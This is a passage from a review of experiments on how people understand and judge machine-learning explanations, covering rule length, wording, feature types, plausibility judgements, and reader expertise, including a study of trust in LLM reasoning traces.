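The main experiments used a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every position corresponds to one in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to notice this and use what they know about that game. Participants chose moves in positions that they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, but only one group received explanations,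 in text and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

The rules use the concept of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. In the terms of noughts and crosses, they are roughly as follows:

- *To win in one move*, complete a line.
- *To win in two*, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
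- *To win in three*, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two.

Among 58 online workers with middling scores before training, those who received explanations did better than the others on positions they could win in two moves. The explanations made no difference on positions they could win in one move. On positions that took three moves, the group with explanations got worse, although both groups had started at the same level.

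To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two conditions. First, the rules must be few enough for people to learn. The researchers treat learning as a search among possible sets of rules and estimate the largest search that people can manage as

*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where *n* is the number of rules a person can take in, *m* is the number of templates a rule can follow, *p* is the number of basic relations and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In this game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so *B* = 32ⁿ, and each additional rule makes the search 32 times larger. Two rules allow 1,024 possibilities, four allow about a million and seven allow about 34 billion. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could take in two rules and a group of students four. The strategy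 for winning in three moves takes seven when written out in full.

The second condition is that applying the rules must take less effort than solving the problem directly. "Complete a line" fails this condition, because anyone who knows that a line wins the game will complete one anyway. The two-move rule meets it, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply the opponent might make. This may also explain why "parent" helped the students reading logic programs so little, since it saved them no steps.

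The window is a plausible explanation, but the experiment supports it only roughly. The researchers estimated the limit on rules within the same experiment instead of setting it in advance, although the online workers who described their strategies were not the ones whose scores they compared. The online workers did better with a two-rule strategy and worse with a seven-rule one, so their limit could lie anywhere in between. It is also uncertain why the seven-rule strategy did harm. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of it. For instance, a player who remembered to make one pair but forgot what had to follow might choose a move that gave up the win.

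The finding of harm also needs replication. Three earlier trials of ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates, middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect of explanations. Ai and colleagues think that the adults knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. The student group in the new experiment ended up with nine people, only two of whom received no explanations, so it was too small to confirm or contradict the result. Because the explanations combined text, highlighted boards and comparisons with wrong moves, the experiment also can't show whether presenting the three-move strategy differently would have been harmless.

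Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a complex strategy in smaller parts, starting with short sub-goals. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) builds on this idea by studying the order in which people learn the concepts, and keeps both conditions of the cognitive window. In principle, the right order could make a long set of rules learnable without removing any.

### The wording of an explanation

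A system can explain one prediction at a time instead of showing the whole model. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared two ways of wording such explanations. They recruited 127 people online to test an imaginary app that used a standard formula to predict whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The formula used the person's weight and gender, how many units they had drunk and over how long, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

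Participants first predicted the app's verdict for 40 people, receiving feedback and an explanation after each answer. They then predicted it for 40 others without feedback or explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the verdict, while a causal explanation gives a reason for it. A control group saw only the verdict.

| Explanation | Example | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
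|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Participants given counterfactual explanations were significantly more accurate than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points. They were not significantly more accurate than participants given causal explanations, but they were clearly more satisfied and trusted the app more. The wording therefore affected how people felt about the app more than how well they could predict it. Participants given causal explanations reported slightly lower satisfaction and trust than those given no explanation, but neither difference was significant.

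Not all of this can be attributed to wording, because the counterfactual sentence contains more information. It tells the reader that 4 units put John over the limit and 3 would not have, whereas the causal sentence gives only one of these facts. Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal explanations because they added nothing to what was already on the screen. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts, for example with a causal explanation that John is over the limit because he drank more than 3 units.

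### Categories and numbers

Warren and colleagues also compared types of feature. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical, meaning they take one of a few separate values. Weight, units and drinking time are continuous, or at least numerical. Participants were more accurate on questions about categorical features, and they improved between the first 40 cases and the last 40 only on those features. On the later cases, the difference in accuracy between gender and weight was almost one standard deviation, far larger than any effect of the explanations on accuracy. The improvement did not depend on which explanation people had seen.

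The researchers point out that the number of values may matter more than the type of feature. In their materials, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while gender and stomach fullness had two each. In the later cases, accuracy rose as the number of values fell.

The choice of cases probably also helped participants with the categorical features. Each question directed them to one feature, and the researchers used only cases in which changing that feature would reverse the verdict. The formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than men, other things being equal, so in the gender questions every woman was over the limit and every man was under it. Participants could have learned this pattern from the feedback and used it to answer every gender question correctly. The same shortcut works for stomach fullness, provided that a full stomach always lowers the estimate.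 The numerical features have no equally simple shortcut, because someone who drank 4 units could be on either side of the limit.

This would explain why people improved only on the categorical features, and why they improved even without explanations. Categories may still have a real advantage, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of it. Two later experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, also found that people understood explanations about categorical features more readily, and Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) extended the work in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. If those experiments selected cases in the same way, they have the same problem.

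A model's designer has to decide whether to convert numbers into categories. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. That seems likely, but an applicant who wants to act on the advice needs to know where "good" begins. The loan tree's income test, "at least $30,000", creates two categories and states the cut-off between them. A tree that split income at ten points would lose much of this advantage.

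### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can be too long to be useful even when it uses familiar words. Some methods explain an image classifier through concepts that people already have names for. Such an explanation might say that the classifier labelled a photograph "bedroom" because it contained a bed, a pillow and a lamp, and give each concept a weight. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how many concepts people can usefully be given. They put the upper limit at 32, although existing methods often used hundreds or thousands.

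The limit of 32 is much higher than the four to seven items that people can hold in memory, probably because the explanation and the photograph both stay in view. But the reader still has to look for each concept in the photograph and consider its weight, so every extra concept adds work even when its name is clear. The limit should also depend on the task. Someone who only wants to know the main reason for a label can stop after the few concepts with the largest weights, while someone simulating the classifier has to consider them all.

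## Judgements of which models are plausible

Short explanations take less work to use, but people do not always find them more convincing. *Inductive and Bayesian Learning in Medical Diagnosis* (Igor Kononenko, 1993) gives an early example. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts rejected the rules a decision-tree algorithm had learned because the rules seemed too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which weighted every attribute of the patient and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it.

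A naive Bayes classifier treats each fact as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose half of the lender's past borrowers repaid their loans. The classifier compares this 50% with the share of borrowers who repaid among those who had each fact in common with the applicant on $24,000:

| Fact about the applicant | Share who repaid | Ratio to 50% | Weight (base-2 logarithm of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
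| No missed payment | 80% | 1.6 | +0.68 |
| Income under $30,000 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| Debts below half of income | 65% | 1.3 | +0.38 |

Multiplying 50% by the three ratios gives a probability of repayment of about 83%. (In general the classifier must rescale its results so that "repays" and "does not repay" add up to 100%, but with these numbers they already do.) The loan tree also approves her. Her clean record and low debts are a sufficient reason for this result, so a trimmed explanation would leave out her income. The naive Bayes explanation still shows her low income as a point against her.

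That third fact can make the model slower to use in a timed test, but it may also make people more willing to trust the verdict and accept the explanation, because a competent loan officer would have looked at income as well. Similarly, a doctor who routinely considers a dozen signs may find a diagnosis based on only two of them careless, even if the two are enough.

Kononenko's result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a list of weights also differs from a tree rule in form. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) came closer to isolating it in work on coronary heart disease. They kept the learned rules unchanged and listed "supporting factors" next to them, meaning attributes that the rule does not need but that differ markedly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare this to describing an elephant. A trunk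 is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but adding the tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a better idea of what an elephant is.

### Rules that contradict expectations

Experts also object to what a rule contains. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained a program to separate patients with early signs of dementia from normal ones, using their age, sex, education and answers on two standard cognitive tests. Doctors normally total the score on these tests and apply a cut-off. One of the program's rules classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

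The problem with such rules is justifiability, although Pazzani and colleagues describe them as less comprehensible. A clerk could apply the rule correctly, but a neurologist would find it unacceptable because not knowing the date counts in the patient's favour.

To fix this, the researchers let an expert declare the direction in which each variable should count, and stopped the program from considering tests that went the other way. Over 50 random divisions of the data, accuracy was 90.7% with these monotonicity constraints and 90.6% without them. The average rule list shrank only from 4.65 tests to 4.30, but the number of tests in the wrong direction fell from 2.13 to zero. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, accuracy dropped to 88.1%.

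The wrong-direction tests had two likely sources. A program chooses the later conditions of a rule from the few patients who met the earlier ones, and in a small group, coincidences can look like patterns. Several tests may also be about equally informative, so the program can pick a strange one over a sensible one. Pazzani and colleagues would have tolerated the violations if accuracy had depended on them, and they point out that a genuine violation might lead to a discovery.

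Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, then asked experts how willing they would be to use such rules in practice. The rules concerned dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. On average, the experts were more willing to use rules learned with the constraints than rules learned without them, and the constrained rules were at least as accurate. If the constraints changed the length of these rules as little as they had in 1997, length can't explain much of the preference.

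### A familiar and an unfamiliar subject

Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011), in *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, considered the reader's knowledge when they studied model size. They had 100 students compare pairs of models, which included trees and sets of rules. One data set was about labour contracts, which they expected the students to know something about, and the other was about prescribing contact lenses, which they expected to be unfamiliar. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students judged larger models more understandable for labour contracts and smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped students follow a decision about a familiar subject, while a lack of knowledge made the complex contact lens models harder to understand.

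This exception refutes the claim that people always judge smaller models easier to understand, but it is much weaker evidence that knowledge caused the reversal. The study covered only two subject areas, and the researchers estimated what the students knew about each. The areas also differ in other ways. The labour data have 16 features and the lens data only four, so a small model of labour contracts may have left out more that seemed important. A better test would add a group of opticians who know little about labour contracts. If knowledge is the cause, their preferences should be the reverse of the students'.

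The survey by Piltaver and colleagues also does not fit the explanation well. The participants all knew about animals, yet they clearly preferred trees with four leaves to trees with ten. However, they had spent much of the survey using such trees to answer questions, and may have been judging how much effort each tree would take to use.

### Longer and shorter rules for similar cases

Fürnkranz and colleagues tried to separate a rule's length from its quality in a series of crowdsourced experiments. They paired a short rule with a longer one that covered about as many cases and was right about as often. Their mushroom data contain such a pair. One condition, a foul smell, matches 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) matches 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible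 ones.

The other rules were about traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of life in cities and the ratings of films. The researchers chose these topics because people could understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. Participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They saw two rules at a time and said which was more plausible, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. The researchers asked for their impression and did not require them to check facts.

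The first experiment collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs. The researchers analysed them with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if a greater difference in length always goes with a stronger preference for the longer rule, −1 if it always goes with a weaker one, and 0 if there is no tendency. The last column comes from a second experiment, which they report for only two subjects.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgements | τ between length and plausibility | τ after a check on the meaning of "and" |
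|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Participants significantly preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference for the other two subjects, traffic and films. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that in about 68% of randomly chosen pairs of judgements, the one with the greater difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule.

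The mushroom result is the largest but the least secure, because it depends on only ten pairs of rules. The researchers treated each of the 250 judgements as a separate data point, but the 25 people who judged each pair were reacting to the same conditions. If the short rule happened to look silly in two or three pairs, that could produce much of the correlation. The safest conclusion is that people didn't penalise length when they only had to read a rule and react to it.

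### The conjunction fallacy

One candidate explanation for the preference is a well-known error about probability. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable than the first. In general,

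P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller. Later researchers suggested that some people also read "and" as combining two groups, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party and means everyone in either group. A participant who read a rule this way would think that each extra condition made it cover more cases, when it actually rules cases out.

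Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving new participants extra screening questions. In each question, one of the two rules had conditions that could not both be true, such as a cap that is both flat and conical, and participants had to prefer the other rule. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.37 to 0.28). By a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent, the drop for cities is too large to be due to chance, but the drop for mushrooms could be.

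Misreading "and" therefore probably explains some of the preference, even though the rules already stated that a case had to meet all the conditions "simultaneously". But the extra screening questions also changed who took part. In the first experiment, 11% of people failed the screening for the city rules and 13% failed it for the mushroom rules. With the extra questions, 31% and 44% failed. The people who remained may have been more careful, and careful people might have cared less about length anyway.

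A learned rule also differs from the Linda problem. In the Linda problem, people judge how probable a conjunction is, whereas in a rule the conjunction is the condition, and what matters is how often the prediction is right when that condition holds. Adding a condition never increases the number of cases covered, but it can make the prediction more reliable. For example, borrowers with a clean record *and* a high income may well repay more often than all borrowers with a clean record. Participants did not know that the researchers had matched the rules for accuracy, so trusting four signs that a mushroom was edible over one was not a fallacy.

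### Confidence, support and relevance

In a third experiment, the researchers did show participants how accurate the rules were, by adding two numbers to each of the film rules. *Support* is the number of films that meet the rule's conditions, and *confidence* is the share of those films for which the prediction is right. In one pair, the short rule predicted a bad rating for English-language films, with a support of 995 and a confidence of 52%. The longer rule added the condition that the film was released in 2010, and had a support of 55 and a confidence of 53%.

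When participants could see each rule's confidence and support, the correlation between confidence and plausibility was 0.24, up from zero when they could not. Support had no significant effect in either case, which fits earlier findings that people neglect sample size. In the example, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the short rule and 13 for the longer one, so the one-point difference in confidence is not meaningful. Adding conditions often raises a rule's confidence on the training data and lowers its support. Showing both numbers could therefore push readers towards longer rules that are less reliable than they look.

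A fourth experiment suggests another reason why longer rules can seem more plausible. Separate groups of people rated how relevant individual conditions or attributes were to the prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the original preferences. For the city rules, plausibility correlated at 0.31 with the relevance of the most relevant condition and at 0.29 with the average relevance. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant attribute but −0.11 for the average. One condition that seems to matter may be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule is more likely to include one. But the mushroom ratings came from only 31 people, and relevance had no measurable effect on judgements about traffic.

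The researchers also expected people to prefer rules with conditions they recognised. In a fifth experiment, they used the links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, and found no significant correlation between this estimate and people's preferences. The links may be a poor guide to what participants had heard of, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of recognition.

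In earlier work on cities, many people also trusted a rule more if its conditions belonged to the same topic. They would accept that a European capital of culture with many book publishers has a high quality of life, but found the rule less plausible if it mentioned newly founded airlines instead of publishers. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) built this preference into a rule learner by using a semantic dictionary to measure how close the attribute names were, and lost little accuracy.

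None of the five experiments involved experts, and Fürnkranz and colleagues want to see the results replicated in other domains. The participants knew too little to check the rules, and superficial cues should have the most influence in that situation. Kononenko's doctors could recognise which signs were missing, so they may have preferred longer explanations for a different reason.

### Perceived explainability of model families

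Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2023) report in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* that users' ratings of models did not show a smooth trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Researchers often assume such a trade-off, with accurate but opaque neural networks at one end and less accurate but transparent linear models and trees at the other. The pattern in the ratings also varied with the complexity of the data. Adding explanations to an opaque model could raise its perceived explainability, depending on the type of explanation.

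In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), a study of two public policy settings, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked people how well they understood a model and tested whether they could anticipate its output and identify its most important feature. On these measures, black-box models with explanations could do as well as models that researchers usually call interpretable. One reason they suggest is that more information about a model may confuse people, which would fit the poor results for eight visible weights in the apartment experiments.

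An auditor can search a small tree from top to bottom but can't do this with a summary of a neural network, so the two kinds of model aren't necessarily interchangeable. Ratings of how explainable a model seems don't reflect this difference unless the raters have to do such a search.

### Learning one reader's preferences

If readers disagree about which models are interpretable, a program could try to learn each reader's preferences. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) did this for models written as short mathematical formulas. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined a population of 256 formulas, favouring those that were accurate and that the user would probably find interpretable. While it ran, the user saw two formulas at a time and clicked on the one they found more interpretable.

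A small neural network turned these clicks into a score. It received six counts for each formula, among them its total size, the number of different variables and the longest chain of operations other than ordinary arithmetic, such as logarithms. If the user preferred formula 1 to formula 2, training reduced the loss

*L* = *s*₂ − *s*₁

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the network's scores for the two formulas. This pushes the preferred formula's score up relative to the other. To avoid wasting clicks, the program asked about the formulas whose scores were most uncertain.

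Sixty-one engineering students used the system on house prices, credit decisions or both, for about ten minutes each time. Virgolin and colleagues then had each student's network rank the same set of roughly 9,000 formulas, and measured the distance between rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and random rankings average 1. On average, the students' rankings were closer to one another (0.13) than to a ranking by size (0.25), though some pairs of students were much further apart.

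These distances are hard to interpret as differences of opinion. All the networks began with the same warm-up training on an older, general formula for interpretability, which would make them more alike, but random variation in training would make them less alike. The researchers did not report how far apart two runs by the same student would be.

At the end, the students chose between formulas from their own session and equally accurate ones that the algorithm had found by minimising size, without knowing which was which. Among the more complex formulas, they favoured their own by about 20% for house prices, but the size-minimised ones by about 7% for credit. Among simpler formulas, they had little preference for either kind. Even the result for house prices doesn't show that personalisation helped, since a single measure based on the average student might have done just as well. The researchers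 could have tested this by offering each student formulas from somebody else's session.

The students also did not know what the variables stood for, so when they chose between expressions such as *x*₁₀ − *x*₁₁ and longer ones, they could judge only the form. The network's six counts also leave out the meaning of the variables, which was Freitas's objection to model size as a measure. Virgolin and colleagues therefore propose working with experts in the subject and giving the network information about which variables appear in a formula and in what context.

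## Experiments with readers of different knowledge

A loan officer, a statistician and a machine-learning engineer could all count as experts on the loan model, but each would know different things. The officer knows why lenders care about debts. The statistician can tell whether a gap in repayment rates is larger than chance would produce. The engineer knows how a tree learner chooses its questions, and therefore which questions might change if the data were slightly different. Studies that compare "experts" with "novices" are hard to interpret unless they specify the kind of expertise.

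It also matters whether the knowledge is supposed to improve understanding or trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to interpret a system's outputs correctly, and trust as perceived confidence in the system's competence. A clerk who always follows the loan tree trusts it but may not understand it, while an auditor who understands the tree well enough to find a fault in it may trust it less as a result.

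### Kinds of knowledge and how researchers measure them

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish domain knowledge, data analysis skill and AI knowledge, and ask researchers to report all three for their participants. Psychologists add need for cognition, a person's willingness to think hard without being required to.

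| Background | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Occupation, years of practice or a self-rating | People with the same job title can know very different things |
| Skill with data and numbers | Questions with right answers, or a self-rating | Someone who calculates well may still analyse data badly |
| Knowledge of AI | Courses taken, tools used at work or a self-rating | Knowing one method may not help with another |
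| Need for cognition | Agreement with statements about mental effort | People may describe themselves too favourably |

People can also learn about the same subject in different ways. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use an earlier scheme with three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge gained through a degree, instrumental knowledge gained through practice, and personal knowledge gained through experience. A medical student has formal knowledge of diabetes, a diabetes specialist also has instrumental knowledge, and a patient has personal knowledge. The patient may know far more than the student about living with the disease but be unable to read a blood test.

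Self-ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least reliable. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, gave 38 people several numeracy tests and asked them to rate their own skills. Self-rated expertise in data science correlated more strongly with self-rated numeracy than with test scores. The researchers conclude that these expertise ratings may have measured confidence more than skill. If so, a study that groups readers by self-rated expertise may be grouping them by confidence.

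How well a person follows an explanation depends on their state at the time as well as their background. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that explains the work plan of a team of robots and people on a building site. The prototype writes different explanations for robotics experts, finance and administrative staff, and non-experts. Because an explanation that suits a robotics engineer in the morning may be too demanding at the end of a shift, it also estimates the reader's current attention and understanding from their feedback.

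### Numeracy and the willingness to think hard

Numeracy might affect interpretability because, according to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people process information, people store several versions of the same information at once. Someone who learns that a model has an F1 score of 0.66 may store the exact figure, called the verbatim representation, along with one or more *gists*, such as "this model is better than the other one" or just "this model works". Gleaves and colleagues expected numerate people to be more able to use the exact version, and people with a high need for cognition to be more willing to use it.

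In one of the numeracy questions, participants had to work out how many sixes to expect in 70 throws of a loaded die on which a six is twice as likely as each of the other numbers. The probability of a six is 2/7, so the answer is 20. A separate test of cognitive reflection measured whether people check their first intuition. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

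The 38 participants included data scientists and specialists in fields such as botany and counter-terrorism. Each tried a program that builds machine-learning models automatically, then rated it on a long questionnaire. Ratings of whether they could make sense of the results clustered separately from ratings of whether they could tell how the program had produced them, and the correlation between the two was only 0.33. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the numeracy and reflection tests rated their ability to make sense of the results roughly half a standard deviation higher on average.

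Gleaves and colleagues interpret this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, but it supports only part of their prediction. Need for cognition clustered with extraversion and conscientiousness rather than with the numeracy tests. Neither that cluster nor expertise in the subject predicted how well people thought they could make sense of the results.

Even the result for numeracy is tentative. Fewer than half of the 86 recruits completed the study, and the researchers used an algorithm to select which variables to keep in the analysis. This method tends to exaggerate the effects of the variables it keeps. The researchers also did not check whether participants had interpreted the results correctly or which representation they had used, so more numerate people may have understood more or may only have felt more comfortable with numbers.

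Few other studies fill this gap. Of the 82 healthcare studies in the review, only three measured need for cognition. One of the three also found that people who are easily satisfied in general were more satisfied with the explanations. This is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of understanding when comparing groups.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations on two tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime, a subject they felt they knew something about. In the other, they predicted what kind of forest covers a piece of land, about which they felt they knew little. Participants had help from a model and were randomly assigned to one of several ways of explaining it:

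- which features matter most to the model overall;
- how much each feature contributed to the current prediction;
- similar cases from the past;
- counterfactual changes to the case.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, their ability to recognise when it was uncertain, and their *calibrated trust*, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations improved none of these. On the crime task, explanations showing the contributions of individual features did best, while those showing counterfactual changes did not improve calibrated trust.

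A likely reason is that people can only check an explanation against what they already know. Most readers can judge whether it makes sense for a model to raise a defendant's risk because of several earlier convictions, but not whether it makes sense to predict spruce because of the distance to the nearest stream. However, the two tasks differ in their data and models, which was also a problem for Allahyari and Lavesson's comparison of labour contracts with contact lenses. The participants were similar on both tasks, so the study compares topics rather than audiences, and adding a group of foresters would have made it much more informative.

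**Problems that some readers could solve.** *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured participants' familiarity with each question separately. The participants were 125 high school graduates recruited online. Each saw eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an entrance exam for engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model released in January 2025. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

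Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. The researchers had randomly assigned them to five groups, one of which saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments both for and against it. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

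| Shown with the problem | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Argument for | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

People who couldn't solve a problem made better decisions with any of the explanations than with the answer alone, by 4.5 to 12.2 percentage points. People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, although those who saw a summary did almost as well. This makes sense because someone who has the solution only needs to compare two answers, and anything else is a distraction or a reason to doubt themselves. Participants who said they knew the solution also had to write down their own answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them harder to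 persuade.

However, the results for people who knew the solution are very uncertain. A score of 61.5% could come from 8 correct decisions out of 13, and 63.6% from 7 out of 11, so some of these groups may have been very small. Even across all levels of familiarity, only 25 participants saw each presentation. The best two groups were right 60.4% of the time overall and the group with bare answers 53.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

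In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning traces seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as arguments on both sides did. People shown the trace accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. With arguments on both sides, they accepted about 68% and 47%, which is the same gap. With the answer alone, the gap was only 6 points. The trace also made people more willing to accept answers in general, so which presentation is better depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one. Palod and colleagues conclude more than these figures suggest, namely that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

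The experiment measured people's trust and their judgement of the answers, but not whether they understood the model. Participants did rate whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so the arguments were not a record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. People evidently felt they understood the process when they had read a clear argument for the answer.

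Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, their decisions were right less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). Readers' sense of having understood an explanation was therefore a poor guide to whether it had improved their judgement.

### Experts and lay readers

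Other researchers have compared people who already differ in their knowledge. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, showed experts and lay users explanations of a model's predictions as charts or as text. Lay users preferred the charts but understood the text significantly better. When the researchers combined the two, lay users in particular understood the combination better than the charts alone, and they did not find it harder to use.

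A designer who gave lay users the form they preferred would have given them the one they misread more often. People who know a subject well have often spent years reading charts about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the experts were helped by their knowledge of the subject or by their practice with charts. The combined form gave readers two chances to get the information, so its success may have little to do with matching a form to an audience.

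Ziadeh and Knoche also argue that domain experts rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often decide from the raw data. Experts care more about how the model works in general, so that they know when to rely on it. An experienced loan officer doesn't need to be told that heavy debts count against an applicant, but would want to know that the tree doesn't use income once someone has missed a payment.

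In *Non-task Expert Physicians Benefit from Correct Explainable AI Advice When Reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave X-rays and diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians from other specialties. They varied whether marks on the image showed where the problem was, and whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human radiologist. The non-radiologists diagnosed considerably more accurately when AI advice came with marks on the image. The radiologists had less to gain, presumably because they could find the problem themselves.

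All the advice in that experiment was correct, so a physician who copied it would have had a perfect score. The marks may have helped non-radiologists see the problem, or they may just have made the advice more convincing, which matters when advice is wrong. In an earlier experiment from the same group, *Do as AI Say* (2021), some of the advice was wrong, and this made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. Radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it carried an AI label, even though human experts had written all of it. The less specialised physicians rated it about the same under either label.

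The healthcare studies in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had mixed results on how experience affects performance. One found that senior physicians performed better than junior ones, while another found no significant differences. In a third, adding explanations to an AI's predictions improved performance most for the more experienced participants and reduced it most for the least experienced. This third result is roughly the opposite of the one with the annotated X-rays.

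The reviewers suggest that some junior participants treated the studies as a chance to test their own skills. The results may also conflict because an explanation can help in different ways. Marks on an X-ray show a non-specialist where to look, which is useful if the advice is correct. Doctors can also weigh an explanation against their own reading of the case, but a junior doctor's reading may not be reliable enough for this. If so, less experienced doctors should benefit most when a system is nearly always correct, and experienced doctors when it often makes mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to vary the system's accuracy and the doctors' experience in the same experiment.

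### Training in AI

In Piltaver and colleagues' survey about animals, data mining experts did better than students at the harder tasks with decision trees. But the experts were already familiar with this kind of model, and the questions had definite answers. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, instead asked people with and without a background in AI for their impressions of imaginary robots that explained their actions in different ways. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers behind its choice of action.

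Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. People with a background in AI tended to assume they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. People without that background tended to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they were hard to follow. Each group also used the explanations in ways the designers had not intended.

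These findings concern trust and perception rather than accuracy, so they don't contradict the animal survey. Training can make people better at applying a model whose parts they know and also more willing to believe that unlabelled numbers mean something. Researchers have seen data scientists misread the output of interpretability tools in much the same way. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than training.

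### Knowledge carried over from another system

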